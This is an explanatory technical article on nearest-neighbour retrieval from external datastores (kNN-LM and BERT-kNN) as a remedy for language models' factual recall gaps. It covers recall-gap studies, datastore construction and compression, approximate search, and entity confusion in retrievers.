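# Nearest-neighbour retrieval from an external datastore as a remedy for language models' factual recall gaps

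## What a pretrained model knows and fails to recall

Nearest-neighbour retrieval from an external datastore is a way to improve a language model's answers to factual questions without changing the model. A program runs the model once over a large body of text and saves each word with a numerical description of the text around it. To answer a question, the program finds the saved descriptions most similar to the question's and mixes the words saved with them into the model's prediction. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method under the name kNN-LM for predicting running text. *BERT-kNN* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) adapted it to factual questions.

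Language models often rank a wrong answer to a simple question above the right one, even when their training text stated the right answer plainly. Nearest-neighbour retrieval targets this weakness.

### Basic terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any stretch of text, it produces a probability distribution over that vocabulary, which is a set of probabilities, one for each token, that add up to 1. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights (or parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens in the training text receive higher probability.

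In next-token prediction, the model predicts each token from the text before it. GPT models and the model behind kNN-LM work this way. In masked-token prediction, the model predicts a blanked-out token in a sentence from the words on both sides. BERT, which Google released in 2018, works this way, and BERT-kNN builds on it.

To make a prediction from text, the model computes hidden vectors, which are long lists of numbers that summarise the text at each position. Nearest-neighbour search (kNN) finds the k stored vectors closest to a given vector. The datastore is the table of stored vectors and their words. The base model is the pretrained model, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

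Researchers commonly score a language model by its perplexity on unseen text, where lower is better. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A model that split its probability evenly among 16 candidates at every step would score 16. Most tokens in ordinary text do not state facts, so a lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better factual answers.

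### The recall gap and the tests for it

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone. The recall gap is the set of facts that the training text stated but that the model does not rank first when asked.

Kassner and Schütze illustrate the gap with the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in ___". BERT's training text included English Wikipedia, and the model predicts a city, perhaps even a German one, but not the correct one, Ulm. For the Swedish composer Hans Gefors, who was born in Stockholm, BERT's top three predictions were Oslo (22%), Copenhagen (18%) and Bergen (9%).

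LAMA, a test set that Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, consists of cloze questions, which are sentences with one blank to fill. Most of the questions come from database entries that link a subject to an object, such as a person to a birthplace. A template like "X was born in Y" turns each entry into a sentence that names the subject and leaves the object blank. Every answer is a single token. The usual score is P@1, the share of questions for which the model's top-ranked token is correct. Researchers average it first within each type of relation and then across types, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

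A correct answer on LAMA may be a guess, since a person's name can suggest their likely country or language. Nina Poerner and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessed facts from two parts of LAMA. The harder subset that remains, LAMA-UHN, has questions of the same form.

Three other test sets use ordinary questions with free-text answers:

- Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, give the example "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?" (December 1972).
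- TriviaQA consists of quiz questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, cite one that asks which New York building, the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, William Van Alen designed (the Chrysler Building).
- HotpotQA requires the answerer to combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A made-up question of this type would be "In which city was the author of *Ulysses* born?" (Dublin).

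A test is closed-book when the model answers these questions without supporting text. The traditional score is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches a listed answer string. Many recent studies have a second language model judge whether the answer means the same thing as a listed one, which is usually more lenient.

### Absent, unlearned or unproduced

A model may give a wrong closed-book answer because the fact never appeared in its training text, because the fact appeared but the model did not learn it, or because the model learned it but still produced something else. The recall gap covers the second and third cases, and a datastore built from the training text could in principle help with both.

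Gu and colleagues measured how many facts are absent from a model's training text. They searched the 97 million documents, all public, used to train nanochat, a family of small models, for the answers to 3,610 Natural Questions items. For 66.2% of the questions, they found a document that actually answered the question. On the remaining third, a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model scored 0.8%. On the questions whose answers were present, a 2.2-billion-parameter model got only 25% right by exact match and 28% when a language model judged the answers.

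It is harder to distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it learned but fails to produce, because the model's output looks the same in both cases. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they paired every right candidate answer with every wrong one and measured the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. Some scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's hidden vectors whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based method, the vectors contain information that the output does not show.

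One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and ranked "Volvo Buses" last. Its output probabilities therefore ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

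Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's score exceeded the best output-based score by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1% and never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorised them, but recognising a supplied answer is still easier than producing one.

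Probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for the largest commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used the models' outputs instead. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage, cut off just before the fact's final element. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually complete the passage or answer a question placed at its end. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there). They counted the fact as recalled only if the model usually got all four right.

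By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason at length before answering, they still could not recall 11–12%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, storage failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

The definitions tend to widen the measured gap, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four questions. Some passages may also have let a model infer an answer it had not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out guessable facts. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when they build training sets. The result is good evidence that large models often store facts they fail to recall, but weaker evidence for the exact proportion.

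Neither study could check what the models had trained on, but *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could, because it used OLMo 2 models, which are released with their full training data. For rare facts from that data, probes on the hidden vectors reached 84%, while the models' answers reached 54%. The percentages come from different tasks, so the 30-point gap does not measure how many facts the models know but fail to recall, but the results are consistent with the other studies. The gap was smaller in larger models.

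### Where recall breaks down

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy. The correct token fixed about two thirds of errors when the model had ranked it second to fifth, and under a third when the model had ranked it below the top thousand.

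The cue comes from the correct answer and carries information about it, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the fact. The finding is still encouraging for kNN methods, which act on this same next-token distribution. If the right first token is often a close runner-up, a modest increase in its probability could put it first, and the base model could then finish the answer on its own.

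Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed that whether a model recalls a fact can depend on how the request is worded. They first trained one copy of a small model on facts in five formats, and another copy on the same facts only as statements. Both copies then learned 1,000 new, invented capitals in the same form, "The capital of X is Y", and could complete that sentence almost perfectly. When prompted with the list format "- Capital of X:", which was not in either copy's training data, the statement-only copy scored 0.0% and the five-format copy 97.7%.

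The difference lay largely in the hidden vector just before the answer. When the researchers added a single fixed direction to that vector in the statement-only model, its accuracy on the list format rose from 0 to 92%, which shows that the facts were already in its weights. Most of these experiments used a model of 410 million parameters, but Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in their 13 much larger models. Large models are trained on far more formats, which may explain why the results differ.

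Reinforcement learning can also improve recall without external text. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers, then tested them on facts that had not appeared in this training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. The original models could usually reach the same answers given enough attempts, but the retrained models got in one or two tries what had previously taken 16 or 32. The training did not help on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the original models almost never answered correctly.

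*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before answering also helps with simple facts that need no derivation. Even filler, the phrase "Let me think" repeated many times, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts first helped more, although invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. These alternatives matter for judging kNN retrieval because they recover some of the same answers the model would otherwise miss, without a datastore.

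### Rare facts

How often a fact appears in the training text strongly affects whether a model can answer a question about it. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% on TriviaQA. To test whether the relationship was causal, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents in the original training text.

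*PopQA*, a question set introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), uses an entity's popularity as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text, since most developers do not publish that text. According to later work, the paper's main result is that models answer reliably from their weights only about popular entities and need retrieved text for the rest.

Newer measurements show the same pattern. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 documents containing the answer as on questions with 1 to 5. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy rose with both the frequency of the entity and the frequency of the specific name used in the question.

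Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether they were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, an S-shaped curve based on the number of parameters and the number of published works on the topic explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. On that curve, ten times as many parameters help about as much as 1,600 times as many works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The number of published works is only a proxy for training frequency, and references are an unusual kind of fact.

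Smith and colleagues measured what models produced, so their curve doesn't show whether a model that missed a fact had failed to store it or failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least-visited fifth, it had stored 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those. Rarity mainly hindered recall in the strongest models they tested, while smaller models also stored far fewer rare facts.

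### The idea behind kNN-LM

Khandelwal and colleagues observed that anyone who knows English can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be followed by the same words, even without being able to name any of his books. On this basis, they divided a language model's work into two tasks, representing a text as a vector and predicting the next word from that vector. They hypothesized that representation is the easier task, and that existing models already do it much better than prediction.

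If so, a model that cannot complete "Dickens wrote" may still give it a hidden vector close to that of "Dickens is the author of". The training text contains the second phrase followed by a title. A search for nearby vectors can find that passage and retrieve the next word, so the model no longer has to produce the title from its weights alone.

The idea depends on different wordings of a request producing similar vectors. This is not guaranteed, because a model has to learn that similarity from varied text. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, the vectors for the statement and list formats were more similar in the model trained on five formats than in the one trained only on statements.

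The cache models that Edouard Grave, Stephen Merity and their colleagues developed around 2016 and 2017 already reused stored hidden vectors. They kept vectors from earlier in the same document, which made it easier to repeat rare words that had just appeared. Khandelwal and colleagues instead stored vectors from the training text.

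## How text becomes a datastore

Each entry in a datastore pairs a key with a value. The key is the hidden vector the base model computes from the text around a token, and the value is that token.

Khandelwal and colleagues write the datastore as a set of such pairs. D is the text collection, split into pairs (cᵢ, wᵢ) of a context and the token that belongs with it, and f is the function that turns a context into a vector:

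(K, V) = {(f(cᵢ), wᵢ) | (cᵢ, wᵢ) ∈ D}

where K holds the keys and V holds the values.

Every occurrence of a token gets its own entry. The main datastore for kNN-LM covers WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. Two of its entries have the value "Carmen". One has a key computed from a passage about Gustav Mahler that ends "including Bizet's", and the other has a key computed from a passage about a London theatre that ends "such operas as Bizet's".

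Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, compare the datastore to the model's own output layer. That layer has one vector for each vocabulary token and gives a token more probability the better its vector matches the current context. A datastore does a similar job with many vectors per token, about 5,000 on average in their experiments.

### Choosing the text

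The simplest source for the datastore is the text that the base model trained on. Any fact in that text that the model cannot recall then has at least one entry in the datastore.

The datastore can also be much larger than the training text. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about 2.9 billion tokens. Its perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model of the same size trained on all 2.9 billion tokens. Perplexity was still falling as the datastore reached that size.

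The text in a datastore needs to resemble the text the model will be used on. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, built one datastore from a mix of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. The mixed datastore lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74, while the mathematics datastore raised it to 11.33. The pattern reversed on mathematical text.

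### Keys from one side or both

kNN-LM computes each key from the text to the left of the token, because its base model predicts the next token. BERT-kNN masks the token and uses the vector at the masked position, so the words on both sides affect the key. If each word is one token, the sentence "Einstein was born in Ulm" produces these entries:

| Value | Text behind the kNN-LM key | Text behind the BERT-kNN key |
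|---|---|---|
| Einstein | (earlier sentences only) | ___ was born in Ulm |
| was | Einstein | Einstein ___ born in Ulm |
| born | Einstein was | Einstein was ___ in Ulm |
| in | Einstein was born | Einstein was born ___ Ulm |
| Ulm | Einstein was born in | Einstein was born in ___ |

With either method, the entry for "Ulm" can help answer where Einstein was born. The entry for "Einstein" is more useful in BERT-kNN, because its key reflects the words "was born in Ulm" and could help fill the blank in "___ was born in Ulm". In kNN-LM, the key for "Einstein" comes from the text before his name, so it has no information about Ulm unless an earlier sentence mentioned it.

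The methods also differ in how much text goes into a key. Khandelwal and colleagues gave the model at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text for each WikiText-103 key, while Kassner and Schütze used only the sentence containing the word. A key made from "He was born in Ulm" has no information about who "he" is. The missing context may help explain why BERT-kNN works much better when a keyword filter first narrows the search to a few relevant articles.

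BERT-kNN stores only words that are a single token in BERT's vocabulary, so it cannot supply answers of more than one token. kNN-LM stores an entry for every token, so a long name takes up several entries.

### Which layer makes the best key

Both base models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. kNN-LM's base model has 16 layers, and the version of BERT in BERT-kNN has 12. In each layer, self-attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The model computes a vector at every stage, and any of these could be the key.

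Khandelwal and colleagues tried six vectors from the final layer, some taken directly after normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard range.

| Key | Validation perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|
| No datastore | 17.96 |
| Input to self-attention, before normalisation | 17.14 |
| Input to self-attention, normalised | 16.76 |
| Input to feed-forward network, before normalisation | 17.06 |
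| Input to feed-forward network, normalised | 16.06 |
| Model output | 17.07 |
| Model output, normalised | 17.01 |

All six helped, but the normalised input to the feed-forward network improved results about twice as much as the model output did. Vectors from the layer below followed the same pattern with slightly worse results. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that self-attention contributes more to representing the context, while the feed-forward network contributes more to predicting the next token. That would fit their idea that models represent text better than they predict it.

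Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different vocabulary and a slightly larger model. Perplexity was 21.75 without a datastore, 20.73 with the output of the last feed-forward network as the key, and 19.17 with its input.

For BERT-kNN, Kassner and Schütze compared the outputs of the last three layers as keys on LAMA. P@1 was 34.7% with layer 10, 39.4% with layer 11 and 36.8% with layer 12, against 27.7% for BERT alone. As with kNN-LM, the best key came from shortly before the end of the network. The 39.4% is also their main result, and they do not list the layer among the settings they tuned on separate questions, so the choice of layer may have inflated that figure slightly.

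Later work has mostly kept the original choice of where to take the keys from. Geng and colleagues took theirs from just before the last feed-forward network in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) used the same position in GPT-2 XL.

In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the average distance between a layer's vectors for different pieces of text. The layer with the most widely spread vectors gave the best kNN-LM perplexity, so a developer with a new model may be able to choose a layer this way without building a trial datastore for each one.

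### Size and build time

The keys need storage equal to the number of tokens times the number of dimensions in each key times the bytes per dimension. The values add little, because each token ID takes only 4 bytes.

BERT-kNN's datastore has 900 million entries, and BERT's vectors have 768 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the keys take about 2.8 TB.

Larger models have longer vectors. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) used Mistral-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Even at 2 bytes per number, each entry takes 8,196 bytes, including the token ID. The paper's datastore for about 1/64 of English Wikipedia took 570 GiB, which implies roughly 39 TB for all of it. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar estimate of 40 TB for 5 billion tokens.

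The mixed collection that Geng and colleagues used averages under 4 bytes of text per token, so uncompressed keys from a 7-billion-parameter model take up more than 2,000 times as much space as the original text.

Computing the keys can also take days. Kassner and Schütze processed 300 contexts per second on each of eight consumer GPUs from 2017. At that rate, 900 million contexts take about 4.3 days. BERT is slow at this because each masked word needs its own pass through the model, so a 20-word sentence takes 20 passes.

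A left-to-right model computes the vectors for every position in a passage in one pass. Khandelwal and colleagues report that saving the keys for kNN-LM took a fraction of the computation needed for one training pass over the same text. Indexing the 103 million saved keys then took about two hours on a single CPU.

### Compressing keys with product quantisation

Fast search generally requires the keys to fit in memory. The server that ran BERT-kNN had 128 GB of memory, but the uncompressed keys take up 2.8 TB. When Kassner and Schütze searched the whole datastore without a keyword filter, they compressed each key to 64 bytes, for a total of about 58 GB. kNN-LM also uses 64-byte keys.

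The usual way to compress the keys is product quantisation, which Hervé Jégou, Matthijs Douze and Cordelia Schmid published in 2011. It cuts each key into equal pieces, and each piece has its own codebook, a numbered list of typical values. For each piece, it saves only the number of the closest value in that codebook.

Suppose that keys have four numbers and the program cuts them into two pairs, with these codebooks:

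| Item | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

For the key (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7), item 0 is closest to the first pair and item 1 is closest to the second. The program saves "0, 1", which takes 4 bits instead of 16 bytes. To use the key later, it looks up both items and gets (1, 0, −0.5, 0.5), which approximates the original.

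The key (1.1, −0.1, −0.6, 0.4) gets the same code as the first key, so the program can no longer distinguish the two. If a query vector equals the first key, its true squared distance is 0 to the first key and 0.21 to the second, but both are 0.07 when calculated from the codes.

To make a 64-byte code, the program typically splits a key into 64 pieces and stores one byte for each, which identifies one of the 256 items in that piece's codebook. A kNN-LM key has 1,024 numbers, so each piece has 16. The program learns the codebooks by grouping similar pieces from a sample of keys. The codebooks take up only about 1 MB in total, but they can represent 256⁶⁴ different vectors because any item for one piece can be combined with any item for another.

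The table below gives the calculated size of the keys in several datastores, before and after each key is compressed to 64 bytes. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) built the largest datastore, shown in the last row, for *Memory Decoder at Scale* from the Pile, a public collection of varied text.

| Text and base model | Tokens | Numbers per key | Full keys | 64-byte keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, kNN-LM | 103 million | 1,024 (4 bytes each) | 422 GB | 6.6 GB |
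| Wikipedia, BERT-kNN | 900 million | 768 (4 bytes each) | 2.8 TB | 58 GB |
| Mixed text, Llama-2-7B | 610 million | 4,096 (2 bytes each) | 5.0 TB | 39 GB |
| Wikipedia, 7-billion-parameter model | 5 billion | 4,096 (2 bytes each) | 41 TB | 320 GB |
| The Pile, Pythia-6.9B | 207 billion | 4,096 (2 bytes each) | 1.7 PB | 13 TB |

Real files are slightly larger, because each code usually comes with an 8-byte ID. Geng and colleagues' mixed-text datastore takes 44 GB, or about 72 bytes per token. The standard tools could not handle indexing and search for the Pile, so the researchers first reduced each key from 4,096 numbers to 256, then applied product quantisation and split the result into parts that GPUs could search in parallel.

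Compressing the keys makes distances less precise, and Khandelwal and colleagues measured part of the effect on WikiText-103. The base model alone had a perplexity of 17.96. Retrieval lowered it to 16.5 with distances calculated from the compressed keys, and to 16.06 when they recalculated the distances to the retrieved neighbours with full-precision keys. The compressed distances therefore preserved about three quarters of the gain.

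Recalculation requires keeping the full keys on disk, so it saves memory but not storage. It also cannot recover a close neighbour that the search missed because the neighbour's code was imprecise. Khandelwal and colleagues used the approximate distances for their larger collections because doing so was faster. The loss would matter more for factual questions if it mainly affected rare tokens.

### Why each model needs its own datastore

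A search works only if the query vector and the keys come from the same model. Vectors from BERT and Mistral-7B have different lengths, so a program cannot calculate a distance between them. Vectors from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 numbers, but distances between them are meaningless because the models were trained separately and the same position in the vector plays a different role in each.

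The values can also be incompatible between models, because models divide text into tokens differently. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, and the same ID can stand for different tokens.

For these reasons, Geng and colleagues built separate datastores for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B from the same text. Further training also changes a model's vectors, so a developer who updates the base model has to recompute the keys.

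A second model with the same vocabulary could use the kNN distribution from an existing datastore, but the original model would have to run on every question to produce the query vector. Training a separate network to imitate the search results can avoid this. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, networks trained on the Pythia-6.9B datastore improved other Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Adapting similar networks from Qwen models to the OLMo family, which has a different vocabulary, required building new datastores with an OLMo model.

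## How the nearest neighbours are found

To answer a question, the program runs the base model on it and computes a query vector in the same way as the keys. The vector comes from the blank in BERT-kNN and from the end of the text so far in kNN-LM. The program then looks for the k keys with the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the query vector.

The simplest search computes the distance to every key. For kNN-LM's main datastore, this would take more than 100 billion multiplications for every predicted token. Some methods skip part of this work and still guarantee the exact result, but Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Faiss library* that these methods are no faster than comparing every key when the vectors are long. kNN-LM instead uses Faiss, Meta's open-source software for vector search, to run an approximate search that checks only a small part of the datastore.

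### Clustered search

With the settings that Khandelwal and colleagues used for kNN-LM, the search works as follows:

1. Before any questions arrive, the program takes a random sample of 1 million keys and uses it to place 4,096 cluster centres, so that most keys have a centre nearby.
2. It assigns each of the 103 million keys to the nearest centre. An average cluster has about 25,000 keys.
3. When a query vector arrives, the program computes its distance to all 4,096 centres and opens the 32 nearest clusters.
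4. It ranks the keys in those clusters by their distance to the query vector.
5. It returns the 1,024 closest keys with their values.

BERT-kNN normally searches only a few articles, but Kassner and Schütze also ran a clustered search over its whole datastore. The table compares the two searches. Its last two rows assume that the clusters searched are of average size.

| | kNN-LM | BERT-kNN, whole datastore |
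|---|---|---|
| Keys | 103 million | 900 million |
| Clusters | 4,096 | 40,960 |
| Clusters opened | 32 | 64 |
| Keys ranked | about 800,000 | about 1.4 million |
| Share of the datastore | 0.8% | 0.16% |

### What approximate search can miss

A close key may be in a cluster that the program does not open. Suppose each key is a single number and two cluster centres are at 0 and 10, so the boundary between the clusters is at 5. For a query at 4.9, the closest key is at 5.1, but it belongs to the cluster around 10. A program that opens only the cluster around 0 might return a key at 4 instead. Opening more clusters makes such misses rarer but slows the search.

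Compressing the keys can also cause misses. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 XL with the same cluster settings as kNN-LM. They found that compression distorted the keys of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

Missing a few neighbours does not always make predictions worse. Xu and colleagues obtained better predictions with approximate search than with exact search, which a later section discusses. Even exact search can return useless neighbours if the keys closest to the query vector come from sentences about something else.

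### How many neighbours to use

A larger k makes it more likely that the right token is among the neighbours. Nishida and colleagues found that with 16 neighbours, the right token was missing more than half the time if it occurred fewer than 10,000 times in the datastore. With 1,024 neighbours, this was true only of tokens that occurred fewer than 10 times. But a larger k also brings in more wrong tokens, which can outweigh the right one.

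Khandelwal and colleagues found that kNN-LM's perplexity kept falling as they raised the number of neighbours, k, to 1,024, and they expected larger values to help further. Most of the improvement may not require that many, since 8 neighbours were enough to beat the best published result on WikiText-103 at the time. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* used 16 neighbours for its main tests of grammar.

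Kassner and Schütze tried 64, 128 and 512 neighbours for BERT-kNN and chose 128. They selected this value for searches within a few articles, which contain far fewer entries than a full datastore.

### The keyword filter in BERT-kNN

BERT-kNN first uses a keyword search to choose up to three Wikipedia articles, then takes the 128 nearest neighbours from only those articles. NEST, a later method for larger models, also selects passages before it compares individual tokens.

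The keyword search uses TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". This scores an article higher if it contains the search terms often, and gives more weight to terms that few articles contain. A basic version of the score is:

score(article) = Σ tf(t) × log(N / nₜ)

where the sum runs over the search terms t, tf(t) is the number of times t occurs in the article, N is the number of articles in the collection, and nₜ is the number that contain t.

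Suppose a collection has 5 million articles, of which 1 million contain "born" and 10 contain "Gefors". With base-10 logarithms, each "born" adds 0.7 to an article's score and each "Gefors" adds 5.7. An article that contains "Gefors" 12 times and "born" once scores 69.1, while one that contains "born" three times but not "Gefors" scores 2.1. Practical versions usually reduce the effect of repeated words. The version in BERT-kNN also counts pairs of adjacent words, such as "Hans Gefors", as terms.

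For questions made from database entries, Kassner and Schütze searched only for the subject, such as "Hans Gefors". If the subject had its own Wikipedia article, they skipped the keyword search and used that article. For other questions, they searched for all the words except the blank.

The filter leaves very little text to search. English Wikipedia had about 5.3 million articles at the time, so the datastore's 900 million entries average about 170 per article. When the program searches a single short article, the 128 nearest neighbours may include most of its entries. The result then depends mainly on how much weight each neighbour gets.

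BERT-kNN scored 39.4% on LAMA with the filter. Without it, BERT-kNN searched the whole datastore and scored 26.9%, slightly below the 27.7% that BERT scored alone.

The filter may not account for the entire 12.5-point difference. The unfiltered search used compressed keys and opened only 64 of the 40,960 clusters, so it probably missed some close neighbours. Kassner and Schütze also tuned their settings only once, with the filter in place, and other values might have suited the unfiltered search better. The database entries identified the subject of each question, but an ordinary user's question would not come with its subject identified.

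### How well vectors distinguish entities

A likely reason for the filter's large effect is that BERT's vectors capture what kind of word belongs in the blank better than they capture which entity the sentence is about. The query vector for "Hans Gefors was born in ___" may be close to the keys from thousands of sentences about other people's birthplaces. Once the filter has selected the article about Gefors, the vector search only has to find the sentence about his birthplace.

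Kassner and Schütze did not test this interpretation directly, though it fits their observation that BERT often predicts the right category, such as US cities, but the wrong member of it.

The filter also makes it clear who "he" is in a stored sentence like "He was born in Stockholm". Such sentences are common. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a system that searches 2 million passages, and notes that the passage with the answer often lacks the name in the question, because articles tend to name people and places once and then refer to them indirectly.

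More evidence about entities comes from passage retrievers, models that turn a question and each passage into vectors and return the closest passages. Unlike the base models in kNN-LM and BERT-kNN, they are trained specifically for search.

In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues compared the retriever DPR with BM25, a keyword method similar to TF-IDF. They wrote 24 types of simple question about named entities and measured how often each method's top 20 passages contained the answer.

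| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| All 24 types of entity question | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "What is the capital of [E]?" | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| "Where was [E] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is [E] married to?" | 35.6% | 89.7% |

DPR did well on common entities and much worse on rare ones. When the researchers plotted its vectors, those for passages that answered birthplace questions were bunched together, which made it hard to pick out the right person's passage. Further training on birthplace questions spread these vectors out and raised accuracy to 73.9%, even though the training and test questions had no names in common. Retraining only the passage encoder raised it nearly as much (to 72.8%), while retraining only the question encoder reached 45.4%, so the main problem was in the stored passage vectors.

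Newer retrievers have closed the average gap with BM25. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, found that three of them scored 70.8–72.4% on the same entity questions, against 71.2% for BM25. Adding a separate vector for each entity mentioned in the text raised one retriever's score from 71.0% to 76.8%. Confusion between entities therefore depends partly on how a model was trained, and the base models behind kNN methods have not been trained this way.

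*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) shows that the problem persists in searches of short image captions. One small retriever did better than BM25 on 28% of queries for a single entity and worse on 40%. On queries with complex conditions, it did better on 73% and worse on 7%. In a typical error, vector search returned captions about purple butterflies for the query "purple flower".

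Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what different people like and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question had two correct documents. Leading models that use one vector per document struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect.

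They also proved that the length of the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return. If some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n, the vectors need at least this many dimensions:

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and 2γ is the minimum gap in similarity between the retrieved documents and the rest. For 100 million entries, k = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 5,217 dimensions, about five times the length of a kNN-LM key. However, factual questions need only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so the bound does not prove that kNN-LM's keys are too short. Vector length also fails to explain all the errors that Weller and colleagues observed. Their smallest test had 46 documents and needed only 12 dimensions, but models with thousands of dimensions could not solve it.

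Some entities are consistently hard to find. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vector for one entity, such as a church, could retrieve the paragraph about a related one, such as its architectural style. Contriever, a widely used retriever, ranked the right paragraph in the top 50 of 800 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This task is harder than finding a named subject, but the researchers could partly predict from an entity's vector whether searches would miss it.

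The factual associations a model learned in training can also affect the search. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers on facts from LAMA. One question was about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician. The retrievers had to rank "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected answer but states a different fact, against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which is false but addresses the question. Across 1,000 such pairs, the largest retriever ranked the sentence with the expected answer higher 65% of the time, and DPR did so 37% of the time.

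If kNN keys have the same bias, a model that wrongly predicts that Gefors comes from Oslo could retrieve contexts followed by "Oslo" and repeat its mistake. Avigad and colleagues did not test such keys. The effect may be weaker for them because a kNN key is computed from text that doesn't include the stored answer.

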